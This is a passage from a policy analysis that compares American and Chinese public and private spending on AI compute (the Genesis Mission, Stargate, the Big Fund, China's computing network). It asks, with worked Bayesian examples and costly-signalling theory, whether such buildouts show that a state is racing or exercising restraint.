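In October 2026 the department announced 12 larger awards, worth $159 million, under the heading of "Super Intelligence". The term is only Trump's name for AI, and the projects are much like the earlier ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) still has "AI" in several project titles but uses the new term in the descriptions below them. A rival that took the new name to mean a state project to build a machine more intelligent than any human would badly misjudge the programme.

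### Frontier models and nuclear weapons

Two parts of the mission deserve more attention from a rival. One is the Transformational AI Models Consortium, led by Argonne, which received $30 million in December 2025 to build "self-improving AI models" for science and engineering, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Self-improvement is one of the main fears about advanced AI, because a system that could design better versions of itself might progress faster than people could control. The published description is much narrower, covering models for particular scientific fields. The funding is also very small compared with the cost of a frontier project, although the consortium can use the laboratories' computers as well.

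The order calls for computers that can support "large-scale model training", so the platform could in principle host a frontier project. None of the projects the department has highlighted is a frontier project. But work on a classified model would not appear in a press release, so a foreign intelligence service would not treat its absence as proof that no such work exists.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, takes part in three of the 18 challenges the White House described in July. It will work with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons using AI agents and simulations. It will also use AI to test new materials for the nuclear arsenal and to trace nuclear material or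 the debris of an explosion to its source.

These projects have a clear military purpose, and some of the work is probably classified. They would worry China for good reason, since making weapon parts faster could help the United States modernise or enlarge its arsenal. But they are evidence about American nuclear policy more than about restraint in AI. A government could use AI to inspect metal castings for warheads and still be willing to stop training more capable models. Tracing nuclear material could help both countries if terrorists obtained some.

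A more serious concern is that Washington could later use the mission to build frontier AI itself. The order brings weapons sites, civilian laboratories, government data and AI companies into one system with common security rules, so much of the organisation would already exist. A cautious Chinese analyst should take this possibility seriously, but the government would still need far more chips than it has now, and the companies own most of the chips.

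### How does it compare with the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time. American consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since 1945, which makes that about $35 billion today. Epoch AI estimates that one large commercial data centre in Abilene costs almost as much, at $31.2 billion.

Even if all $5 billion in federal commitments were new, the total would be about a seventh of the Manhattan Project's cost and a sixth of Abilene's. The $434 million for research projects is about one-eightieth of the Manhattan Project's cost. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested that much in less than five hours, on average. Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor", and ten years of funding at the Senate committee's proposed ceiling would total less than $5 billion.

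This comparison is slightly unfair to Genesis. The Manhattan Project had to build whole factories and towns, while Genesis can use laboratories, supercomputers and data that the government has paid for over decades. The ten laboratories under the Office of Science alone have an operating budget of $9.8 billion and more than 28,000 staff. But most of the staff do other work, and the government would keep the laboratories open regardless of its AI policy.

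Trump compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project only in "urgency and ambition", which are harder to measure than money. The two are otherwise very different. The Manhattan Project was a secret military programme with one aim, to build a bomb before Germany did, while Genesis invites universities to apply for grants, publishes lists of the winners, and spreads its money over hundreds of problems.

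### What can a rival infer?

Chinese officials who read only the speeches would probably conclude that Washington is racing. Gil has repeatedly presented the mission as competition with China, and in the July announcement Interior Secretary Doug Burgum spoke of winning "the global race for AI". But Gil was also asking Congress for money, and talk of a Chinese threat is a good way to get it, so even an official who wanted only better fusion reactors might describe the mission this way.

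The budget is better evidence than the speeches, and it suggests that the government wants AI for science but has not been willing to pay very much for it. The administration tried to fund its supercomputers with leftover hydrogen money while proposing cuts to other research, and Congress refused to let it use that money. In November Gil admitted that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". A state that saw Genesis as its main way to win a race would probably have funded it more generously.

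Washington's low spending is compatible with either restraint or racing. Companies are already building the frontier systems at their own expense, so even a government that was racing could leave most of the work to them and spend a little public money on using the results.

The mission's scientific work is also compatible with restraint, since a restrained state could pursue better medicines and cheaper electricity without training more powerful general-purpose models. The likelihood ratio for Genesis is therefore probably only a little below one, mainly because the platform and Solstice would make a future state-run frontier project easier. The ratio would fall much further if the department began reserving very large amounts of compute for training general-purpose models, or if Congress voted tens of billions of dollars for that purpose.

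## What has Beijing committed to AI compute?

China's central government has committed far more public money to AI and the chips it runs on than the US government has to the Genesis Mission, but the exact difference is hard to determine. Chinese officials publish very large totals that overlap, include a lot of spending outside AI, or forecast what companies will spend. The largest state plan journalists have described remains unconfirmed.

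### How the state funds work

Beijing's clearest commitment is to chipmaking. Through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", the state buys shares in companies that manufacture chips or supply chip factories. The fund started in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan and raised 204.1 billion more in 2019. Its third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), about as much as the first two combined. The finance ministry holds the largest stake, and state-owned banks and local governments' investment firms also invest. Lim (2024), in *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*, compares the third round with the CHIPS Act, a similar US commitment that offered $53 billion to companies that make advanced chips in the United States.

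The results have been mixed. SMIC, which the fund invested in, made an advanced chip for Huawei's phones that surprised the US government. But China's corruption watchdog has investigated the fund's head, and a chipmaker supported by the city of Wuhan closed in 2021 without producing any chips commercially. A rival that assumed all the spending became computing power would overestimate how much China has.

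In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund, with 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and a 13-year horizon. It invests in young companies throughout the AI supply chain, from computing power and data to robots. Cao's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* describes it as a joint venture between the third Big Fund and Guozhi Investment, the state-backed company that manages it. Fund managers usually put in only a token sum, so almost all the money probably came from the Big Fund, and adding the 60 billion yuan to the Big Fund's 344 billion would count that money twice.

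Beijing also invests public money through government guidance funds. A national fund invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds, often run by private venture capitalists. The smaller funds then buy stakes in companies. Local governments and private investors add money along the way. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that the planning and finance ministries launched a 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) fund of this type in 2025 and hope to attract a trillion yuan in total. AI is only one of the fund's fields, which also include quantum technology and medicines.

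Wang puts the commitments of all China's guidance funds at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024. A rival that took this figure for an AI budget would greatly overestimate China's AI spending, because it counts money that investors have promised rather than paid, has built up over two decades, and includes ordinary infrastructure. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023.

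The people who choose the investments also have their own aims. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before their next review, so they often require companies to invest in the local economy. Companies can face demands for profits within three to five years on money that Beijing meant to invest for 15 or 20. And because the state receives shares, it may recover some of what it spends, so the size of a fund overstates the cost to the government.

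### From "East Data, West Computing" to the "six networks"

Much of China's demand for computing is in its eastern cities, but land and electricity are cheaper in the west. In February 2022 the government launched a separate data-centre programme, "East Data, West Computing", to process eastern data in western data centres. It has since set up eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*.

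After building computing capacity, officials drew up an action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, to link the country's public computing resources under common standards by 2028, so that customers can find and rent capacity wherever it is. Chinese media often compare the result to an electricity grid, which lets households use power without owning a generator.

In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, made the computing network one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside those for water, electricity, telecommunications, logistics and underground city pipes. Party and state leaders included it again in economic guidelines in October. A week later, Xi Jinping visited data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, where he called the network an important decision of the party leadership and told officials to finish the remaining projects on schedule, according to 聯合新聞網's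 *習近平赴內蒙古考察 要求搞好「算力中心」建設*. In late November three government bodies published a roadmap to 2030 that calls for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips and faster links between computing hubs and their customers, according to *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026).

The network therefore has the personal backing of China's leader and a place in its five-year plan. Its financing is much less settled.

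### Who pays for the data centres?

In July 2026 Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The figure is an estimate, not a budget. *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026) attributes it to "relevant institutions", and Jiang expected companies to provide most of the money.

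China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, has contracted for more than 7 GW of AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That is over two-thirds of Stargate's 10 GW target, although the article does not make clear how much is running or whether the figure covers whole facilities. Private companies are also investing. In Inner Mongolia alone, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have together invested more than 200 billion yuan (about $29 billion), according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

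The industry ministry expects a similar sum, 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion), to be invested in information infrastructure by the end of 2030. That category also includes mobile networks and broadband, and the total for the previous five years was already 3.7 trillion yuan. TecnoAndroid's *Cina, 488 miliardi per quadruplicare la potenza IA entro il 2030* nevertheless presents the new figure as money that the government has set aside for AI computing. The two forecasts probably overlap, so adding them would count many of the same data centres twice.

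Some public money has reached AI projects through the policy banks, which lend to support government aims. By the end of October 2026, three of these banks had provided 800 billion yuan ($119 billion) in capital for infrastructure and industrial projects, according to Xinhua's *China issues 800 bln yuan via financial instruments to expand investment* (2026). Roughly 440 billion yuan of this went to categories that mention AI, but those categories also include consumption, clean energy and medicine. The banks gave no separate figure for data centres, so the amount for compute could be far smaller.

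### What happened to the 2 trillion yuan plan?

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a plan closer to a state version of Stargate. Its unnamed sources said the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on connected data centres across the country. Most of the money would come from government debt, including special bonds with terms of over ten years, and from state investment funds. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology. Spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would be additional.

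The sources also said the plan was still in early discussions and could change. Avcioglu (2026) noted that neither the NDRC nor the finance ministry had announced it.

Since then the government has continued with the network, but there is no public sign that it has adopted this way of paying for it. The NDRC's July estimate was twice as large and relied mainly on company funding. On 28 August the agency was still studying how to combine different sources of finance for the six networks, according to 东方财富网's *国家发展改革委：加快投放资金 推动“六张网”“两重”建设* (2026). Published accounts of the October guidelines and the November roadmap mention neither 2 trillion yuan of state money nor an 80% quota, though the roadmap calls for better Chinese chips.

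China's special long-term bonds also do not show how much Beijing has committed to AI compute. China has finished issuing these bonds for 2026, raising 1.3 trillion yuan (about $193 billion), according to 24 Chasa's *Китай емитира специални свръхдългосрочни държавни облигации за 1,3 трилиона юана*. Of this, 800 billion yuan is for strategic projects and security, a category broad enough to include data centres. Most of the rest helps consumers replace old goods and factories replace old equipment.

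The June report and the July estimate could both be right. The 4 trillion yuan might include 2 trillion of state money, especially if officials count China Mobile's spending as corporate investment. The ministries may also have reduced the state's share after June, or Bloomberg's sources may have described only one of several options. For now, a rival should treat the 2 trillion yuan as money Beijing has considered spending but has not committed.

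### How much computing power does China have?

China's "intelligent" computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reports 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. A translator's note in CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* defines "intelligent" computing as computing suitable for training or running AI. The total covers the whole country, so it does not measure what the state owns.

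One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Chips can do many more calculations per second with short, approximate numbers, which are good enough for most AI, than with the long ones many scientific simulations need. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the Chinese series uses 16-bit numbers. The South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains that the Chinese method gives much higher figures because Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, uses a more demanding standard.

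An H100 can do about a million billion 16-bit calculations per second, so a thousand of them make about one EFLOPS. By this rough conversion, China's total would equal about 2.2 million H100s, only about twice the estimated capacity of the Abilene data centre.

But this conversion is based only on theoretical speed, while real performance also depends on memory, the connections between chips, and software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are catching up in their specifications but depend on unstable, poorly documented software. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Location matters too, because a company can train a large model much more easily on 100,000 chips in one place than on the same number spread across ten cities.

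The official figure may also be incomplete. Tao cites an Epoch AI estimate that China has about 15% of the world's AI compute and the United States about 70%. Epoch's world total for the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so a 15% share would be 3 million. The official figure for the same date, 1,590 EFLOPS, converts to only about 1.6 million. The difference may simply be because the 15% estimate is older than the world total, or because the official statistics miss some companies' chips. Still, any single number for China's compute could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

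The industry ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS. By the same rough conversion, that would be nearly 10 million H100-equivalents, about half of what Epoch projected for the American Stargate sites by 2029. Reaching it would take growth of about 40% a year, far below the latest rate of 177%. Governments often set targets they expect to beat, so the lower rate does not mean that Beijing plans to slow down.

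### What does Beijing want the computing for?

Self-sufficiency is the most obvious aim of the chip funds, and it also explains Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips. The ministries created the AI fund days after the United States tightened its export controls in January 2025. In an October 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the party's leading theoretical journal (translated by Ginger River Review), the network scientist Liu Yunjie wrote that China was still behind in advanced chips and faced a foreign technology blockade. He warned that a shortage of computing could hold back the AI industry, manufacturing and even national defence.

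A country that depends on its rival for chips has good reason to develop its own, whether or not it would accept limits on frontier AI. But a domestic chip industry would also let China run a frontier project that the United States could no longer obstruct. American analysts could reasonably see the chip funds as both a defence against export controls and preparation for a race.

The plans for the network give more prominence to spreading AI through the economy. On the day Xi visited Ulanqab, Premier Li Qiang led a cabinet meeting on "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into other industries. The ministers wanted practical uses to lead innovation and repeated that China should guard against AI's risks. The national computing platform already has more than 10,000 business users, and officials want to make computing cheap enough for small firms. Like most Genesis projects, this work is compatible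 with restraint.

The network also supports poorer regions and a weak economy. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia once known for potatoes, has cheap wind and solar power and a climate cold enough to cool servers for nearly ten months of the year. Inner Mongolia had 363 EFLOPS by August 2026, about a sixth of the national total in June, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026).

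Chinese investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets fell by 5.7% in the first half of 2026, and property investment fell by 18%, according to 정 in *中, ‘6대 기반시설망’ 구축에 1500조 투자…AI·전력·물류 전국 연결*. Spending on the six networks could replace some of that lost investment. An unnamed government adviser told Reuters that such projects made little economic sense and would probably lead to more borrowing to repay old debts. If the adviser is right, part of the buildout is more about creating jobs than competing to develop the most capable AI.

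Frontier training is nevertheless one of the purposes. According to CSET's introduction to the 2025 notice, the industry ministry sought better data-centre technology chiefly to support AI training and inference (running finished models). The new plans include clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips, far larger than most Chinese data centres. A national supercomputing site in Zhengzhou already runs more than 60,000 Chinese AI chips for scientific research and AI. A site of this size might be able to train a large model, depending on how good the chips are.

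The network could also make scattered chips useful for training. Liu hopes to connect China's data centres into "one immense supercomputer", and he cites Chinese tests in which training a model at sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training it at one site. As chief scientist of a laboratory that develops such networks, he has an interest in promoting them. Even if the result is sound, it is far from showing that dozens of data centres with different chips could train a frontier model together. If they could, the network would bring China much closer to a national frontier project than any single data centre does now.

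Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI currently develop China's leading models. The published plans describe computing that they and others could rent, not a model that the state would train. Beijing's approach resembles Washington's in this respect, but the Chinese state is much more involved in supplying the computing.

### How much of the capacity is idle?

China has, or until recently had, more computing capacity than it could use well. Wang reports that developers proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the western regions that the government wanted to develop. Many data centres stood idle or ran at 20–30% of capacity, and Wang counts more than 100 scrapped projects. The national supercomputing network used less than half of its resources before its centres began to share work, according to 央视财经's *又一万亿级投资周期开启！“算”出我国数字经济新底座* (2026).

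Demand has risen since then. The same report puts China's daily AI use at more than 140 trillion tokens, over 1,000 times the level two years earlier, and claims that the supercomputing network now runs at full capacity. The report comes from the state broadcaster's finance channel, which has little reason to emphasize failures. Still, demand has grown so fast that Wang's figures probably overstate how much computing capacity is idle today.

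Chinese leaders still consider waste a problem. In Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people with plans for almost 90 data centres, Xi said he worried about everyone rushing into the same industries and then abandoning them (曾, *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲*, 2026). The NDRC had given a similar warning about the computing network in July (证券时报, *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号*, 2026). It has also tightened approval of new data centres.

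With these warnings, Xi was asking for better-planned construction, not less capable AI, and on the same visit he told officials to finish the projects on time. Wang gives no reason for the hundred scrapped projects, but with so much capacity idle, weak demand is a more likely explanation than caution about AI. The approval rules do give Beijing a way to slow construction if it ever wanted to. How well they would work is uncertain, since Wang found that earlier campaigns against wasteful competition had achieved little.

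### How do the two countries' sums compare?

The table lists the main sums for both countries. Many overlap, so adding up the columns would count some money twice. Dollar values for China use the exchange rate at the time of each announcement.

| Programme | Sum | Years | Whose money? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| Investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026 | Private | Planned; includes some spending abroad or unrelated to AI |
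| Stargate | $500 billion | 2025–2028 | Private | Planned |
| CHIPS Act | $53 billion | From 2022 | State | Committed, for chipmaking |
| Genesis Mission, federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Not stated | State | Committed, but not all of it may be new |
| Genesis Mission, companies | $2.5 billion | Not stated | Private | Promised, partly as services |
| **China** | | | | |
| Computing network, NDRC estimate | 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) | 2026–2030 | Mostly companies, both state-owned and private | Forecast |
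| Information infrastructure | 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) | 2026–2030 | Not stated | Planned; includes telecoms |
| Data-centre plan reported by Bloomberg | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Five years | Mostly state | Unconfirmed |
| Policy-bank capital | 800 billion yuan ($119 billion) | 2026 | State | Provided; share for compute unknown |
| Third Big Fund | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | From 2024 | State | Committed, for chipmaking |
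| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | 2025–2038 | State | Committed; mostly part of the third Big Fund |
| Venture capital guidance fund | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | From 2025 | State | Committed; AI is one of several fields |
| Private computing companies in Inner Mongolia | Over 200 billion yuan (about $29 billion) | Up to mid-2026 | Private | Reported |

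The NDRC's 4 trillion yuan would average about $118 billion a year. That is close to Stargate's planned average of $125 billion, but about a sixth of what the four American companies expect to invest in 2026. The difference in computing power may be smaller than the difference in spending, because labour, materials and construction cost less in China.

The Chinese state is more responsible for its country's buildout than the US government is for Stargate. Party leaders adopted the network as national policy, state companies are building part of it, and state banks have invested in AI projects. If Beijing carried out the plan Bloomberg described, it would spend about $59 billion a year on data centres, mostly from public funds. That is more than ten times the total that American agencies have committed to Genesis.

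## How strongly does the spending count against restraint?

Spending is usually better evidence of priorities than speeches, because money spent on one purpose cannot be spent on another. Four American companies plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, and Chinese planners expect 4 trillion yuan of investment in computing networks by 2030. No public programme in either country for AI safety, or for checking that others respect a limit on AI, has funding close to these sums. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that both countries care much more about having AI than about controlling it.

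The gap between promises and rules also supports the sceptic. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), every major player claims to support "responsible AI" but postpones or weakens the constraints that would give the phrase meaning, because each is trying to lead.

Construction may also make restraint harder later. OpenAI's Ohio lease runs for 20 years, and the project could bring large payments to local schools. A government can stop a project early by refusing a permit, but ten years later it may have to explain to lenders, workers and towns why finished buildings are idle. In the language of costly signals, a country that borrows heavily to build is tying its hands in a way that commits it to competing rather than to restraint.

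This lock-in may be the sceptic's best argument, because it does not depend on what anyone intends today. A state could start building with no wish to race and later find it too expensive to stop. But how expensive depends on what it would have to stop. If it agreed not to train more capable models, its data centres could still run existing ones for paying customers, so their owners would keep at least part of their income. Shutting the data centres down would be far more expensive. Chips also become outdated within several years, so a government could let its compute shrink by not replacing them. And if a government did accept large losses to hold back, a rival would have more reason to believe its restraint was real.

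### Does the price show what a government wants?

The size of an investment is evidence against restraint only if the investor expects to lose money on it. Suppose a company spends $30 billion on a data centre and expects to earn the equivalent of $35 billion from it, after allowing for interest and delay. The investment shows that the company expects customers, but it gives almost no evidence about whether its government would accept limits on frontier AI.

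States seem to spend on their armed forces in a similar way. Altman and Quek (2024) collected the examples of sunk costs in mainstream international relations research for *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* and found almost no clear case of a state wasting money just to show its resolve. States preferred to spend on things that would help them win a war, or to pay some of the war's costs in advance. A data centre fits this pattern well.

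Spending that investors do not expect to recover is better evidence against restraint than the rest. The US government's share of this spending is fairly small and consists mostly of land, faster permits and research grants. China's chip funds are stronger evidence, because the government has put public money into an industry where it could easily lose some of it. But American export controls give China a reason to make its own chips even if it is exercising restraint. If AI companies have overestimated demand and lose hundreds of billions of dollars, those losses will not show determination either, because the companies did not expect them.

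The comparison with safety budgets has a similar weakness. Patell and Guest note that governments and AI developers already want AI systems to follow instructions, so paying researchers to work on this is weak evidence of restraint on its own. Budgets also leave out the main sacrifice in holding back. A government that gives up a frontier project may spend nothing, but it loses whatever the system would have done for it. The size of a country's safety budget is therefore a poor measure of how much it is holding back.

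Officials may still read more into spending than they should. In a survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, both sunk costs and tied hands changed how members of Israel's parliament judged a state's resolve. But in the three controlled experiments in Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), receivers did not respond to sunk costs as senders expected. Neither study covered AI or restraint, so it is hard to predict how Chinese or American leaders would react to each other's data centres.

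### Why a restrained state would also build

States that want only to be safe often frighten one another, because many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe. Robert Jervis analysed this problem, called the security dilemma, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on his work, explains that the dilemma can lead even states with compatible goals into competition and war.

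Yoder describes how scholars usually model the dilemma. Each state chooses whether to cooperate without knowing which of two sets of preferences the other has. The two sets closely match those of the restrained state and the racing state, and the table applies them to AI.

| Outcome | Restrained state | Racing state |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both hold back | It builds and its rival holds back |
| Second | It builds and its rival holds back | Both hold back |
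| Third | Both build | Both build |
| Worst | It holds back and its rival builds | It holds back and its rival builds |

The two types differ only in which outcome they consider best. If the rival is building, both prefer to build, because holding back alone is the worst outcome for either. They behave differently only when they expect the rival to hold back. The United States and China are both building, so neither country's behavior currently shows which type it is.

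According to Jervis, states are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by being exploited, would gain little by exploiting others, and expect each other to cooperate. Advanced AI might not meet any of these conditions. If leaders believe that the country with the best AI will dominate the others, even a state that would prefer restraint will be afraid to hold back alone. So a buildout reveals less about leaders' intentions the more decisive they expect AI to be.

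The fear of falling behind explains China's buildout better than the American one. China has less compute than the United States and cannot freely buy the best chips, so even a restrained China would have an obvious reason to build. That fear is a weaker explanation for a large American lead, although a restrained government might still want some margin in case it had underestimated China. The companies responsible for most of the American lead also fear falling behind one another, and an agreement with Beijing would not change that.

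States also build compute for other reasons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that scholars tend not to call the whole AI competition an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. They agree, however, that it could include an arms race in military uses of AI. The review also mentions research on the US-Soviet space race that emphasises prestige. A government might likewise want a famous supercomputer or a leading national AI company for prestige, even if it would accept limits on the most dangerous systems.

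Observers have misread competitive behaviour before. America's conflict with Britain in the late nineteenth century was a poor guide to how the United States would behave later. According to Yoder, the United States repeatedly quarrelled with Britain over issues in the Western Hemisphere, and its high tariffs made Britain unsure whether it would support an open world economy. But the quarrels mattered far more to the United States than to Britain, and once they were settled in America's favour, the two countries had largely compatible goals on the issues that mattered to both.

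But a state might not stay restrained while its rival builds more compute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold. American officials could therefore help start a race by treating every Chinese data centre as proof that one is under way.

### Having compute and using it to train frontier models

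A data centre lets its owner train a more capable system, but the owner still has to decide to do so, and satellite images would not easily show whether it had done so.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that a compute buildout can be mistaken for a push toward AI dominance. It critiques a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who suggested that rival states could deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. For this to work, each side must know how far the other has got. In the article's hypothetical example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. China's actual computing network, which rents capacity to thousands of businesses, would be easy to misread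 in the same way.

A rival can also be stronger than its compute suggests. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model, released in January 2025, with considerably less money and infrastructure than American companies used for frontier models. Its success surprised senior American officials. A country could therefore make dangerous progress through better algorithms while its data centres looked unremarkable.

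Compute still matters, because a state without enough of it cannot train the largest models. But how the owner uses the compute is much better evidence of its plans. OpenAI has already trained a leading model at Abilene, and a rival can learn more about OpenAI's plans from that than from the size of the campus. The rival still cannot tell from it whether Washington would stop such training as part of a deal.

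### A worked example

How much a buildout should change an observer's view of a rival depends on how often a restrained state would build. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is restrained. She believes there is an 80% chance that a restrained state would build a certain data centre, because of the security dilemma and the other benefits, and a 98% chance that a racing state would.

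Of 1,000 rivals like this one, 200 would be restrained, and 160 of those would build a data centre. The other 800 would be racing, and 784 of those would build one. So 160 of the 944 builders, or about 17%, would be restrained. When the analyst sees the data centre, her estimate of the probability that the rival is restrained should fall only from 0.20 to 0.17.

Only 56 of the rivals give up the project, and 40 of those are restrained, so if she learns that her rival has given it up, her estimate should rise to about 0.71. This changes her estimate far more than a buildout does, because a restrained state is ten times as likely as a racing one to give up the project, whereas she expected almost any rival to build.

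The table adds three variations. In each, the analyst starts from the same estimate of 0.20.

| What the analyst sees | Probability if the rival is restrained | Probability if the rival is racing | Her new estimate that it is restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buildout | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| A forgone project | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| A buildout that most restrained states would avoid | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
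| Five independent buildouts | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| A cancelled project, if racing states cancel one in ten for other reasons | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

If a restrained state would build with probability 0.30, one buildout lowers the analyst's estimate of restraint to 0.07, and the sceptic is largely right. A single buildout at least halves the estimate only if that probability is about 0.44 or lower. Much of the disagreement between the sceptic and their critics is about how likely a restrained state would be to build.

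The number should vary from project to project. A restrained state would very likely build a network that rents cheap computing to small firms, so such a network should barely change the estimate. A restrained state would have much less reason to reserve several hundred thousand advanced chips for training general-purpose models, especially if its rival had no comparable project. For a project like that, 0.30 might be too high.

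A cancelled project can also be weak evidence of restraint. If racing states often drop projects because the money runs out or a tenant leaves, and the analyst cannot tell why a project ended, its cancellation raises her estimate of the probability of restraint only to 0.33. OpenAI's decision not to expand at Abilene would deserve even less weight, because the companies' reasons were commercial.

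### Why five buildouts are not five pieces of evidence

Each buildout in the example is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.82 (0.80 ÷ 0.98), but several can add up. Five independent buildouts have a combined ratio of about 0.36 (0.82⁵), which lowers the estimate from 0.20 to 0.08. A sceptic might therefore argue that Stargate, the Genesis Mission, the chip funds and the computing network are damning together, even if each is weak evidence alone. But these programmes are split between two countries, so a rival judging either country has fewer of them to count.

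The calculation also assumes that the buildouts are independent, meaning that once the analyst knows whether her rival is restrained or racing, learning about one buildout does not help her predict the next. Real buildouts usually share causes. If demand for AI rises, a restrained country's companies will probably build in several places at once. If its government fears falling behind, it may approve them all for that reason. In the extreme case, where one cause explains all five buildouts, the other four add nothing to the first and the estimate stays at 0.17.

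Most of the money in China's AI investment fund seems to come from the third Big Fund, so the two funds are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The Texas and Ohio data centres aren't fully independent evidence either, because both depend on OpenAI's forecasts of how much computing it will need. For real buildouts, the right answer in the example is probably between 0.08 and 0.17.

The size of a buildout matters too. A restrained state might want enough compute to keep up with its rival but see little reason to build three times as much. An analyst therefore learns more by asking how likely each type of state would be to build at the scale and speed she observes than by recording only that her rival built.

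### Can a state buy trust?

Spending on compute may be weak evidence against restraint, but Patell and Guest argue that a government would probably fail to prove its restraint by spending heavily on something else if the prize were decisive power over other countries. Their argument is about restraint in use, but part of it applies to building too.

In their model, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. It may be restrained or aggressive, and it can send a signal before its rival decides whether to attack. Suppose a war would cost each side 10 and dominating the rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive state. A restrained state would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 50. Any sunk cost large enough to deter an aggressive state from sending the signal would therefore also deter a restrained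 one.

Tying hands works better in the model. If the state would lose more than 50 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive state would keep it. The rival would not learn whether the state was aggressive, but it would have less to fear either way.

Two problems make this difficult in practice. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to deter a state today may no longer deter it once AI has made it much richer and stronger. Other countries might also be unable to punish it by then. The second, the type shift problem, is that a restrained state may later become aggressive. If a rival would lose 100 by being dominated and 10 by going to war, it would do better to attack whenever it thought the chance of such a change was above one in ten.

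Restraint in building raises similar versions of both problems. Even a few hundred billion dollars may be small compared with what leaders hope to gain from advanced AI, so neither a large buildout nor a large donation to safety research would reveal much about how far they would go. Data centres can also outlast the government that allowed them. The Ohio lease would run through several presidential terms, so a Chinese analyst confident that the current president would accept limits would still have to worry about what a successor might do with the compute.

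The argument about imitation applies less well here, because a state that gives up a frontier project also gives up the lead it might have exploited.

The model also assumes that the advantage would be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. A state could not realistically test an attack meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and the rival could use decoys or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, states have less to gain from pretending to be restrained, and trust should be easier to build. Patell and Guest likewise think reassurance would be more feasible if adversaries were unsure that decisive power was possible or that the United States wanted it. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection,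 warns that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so even a mistaken fear of domination could lead to an attack.

### Something to bargain with

Large data centres could also help the two countries reach an agreement. A country with no advanced compute has very little to offer a rival, so building data centres could give a government something to bargain with.

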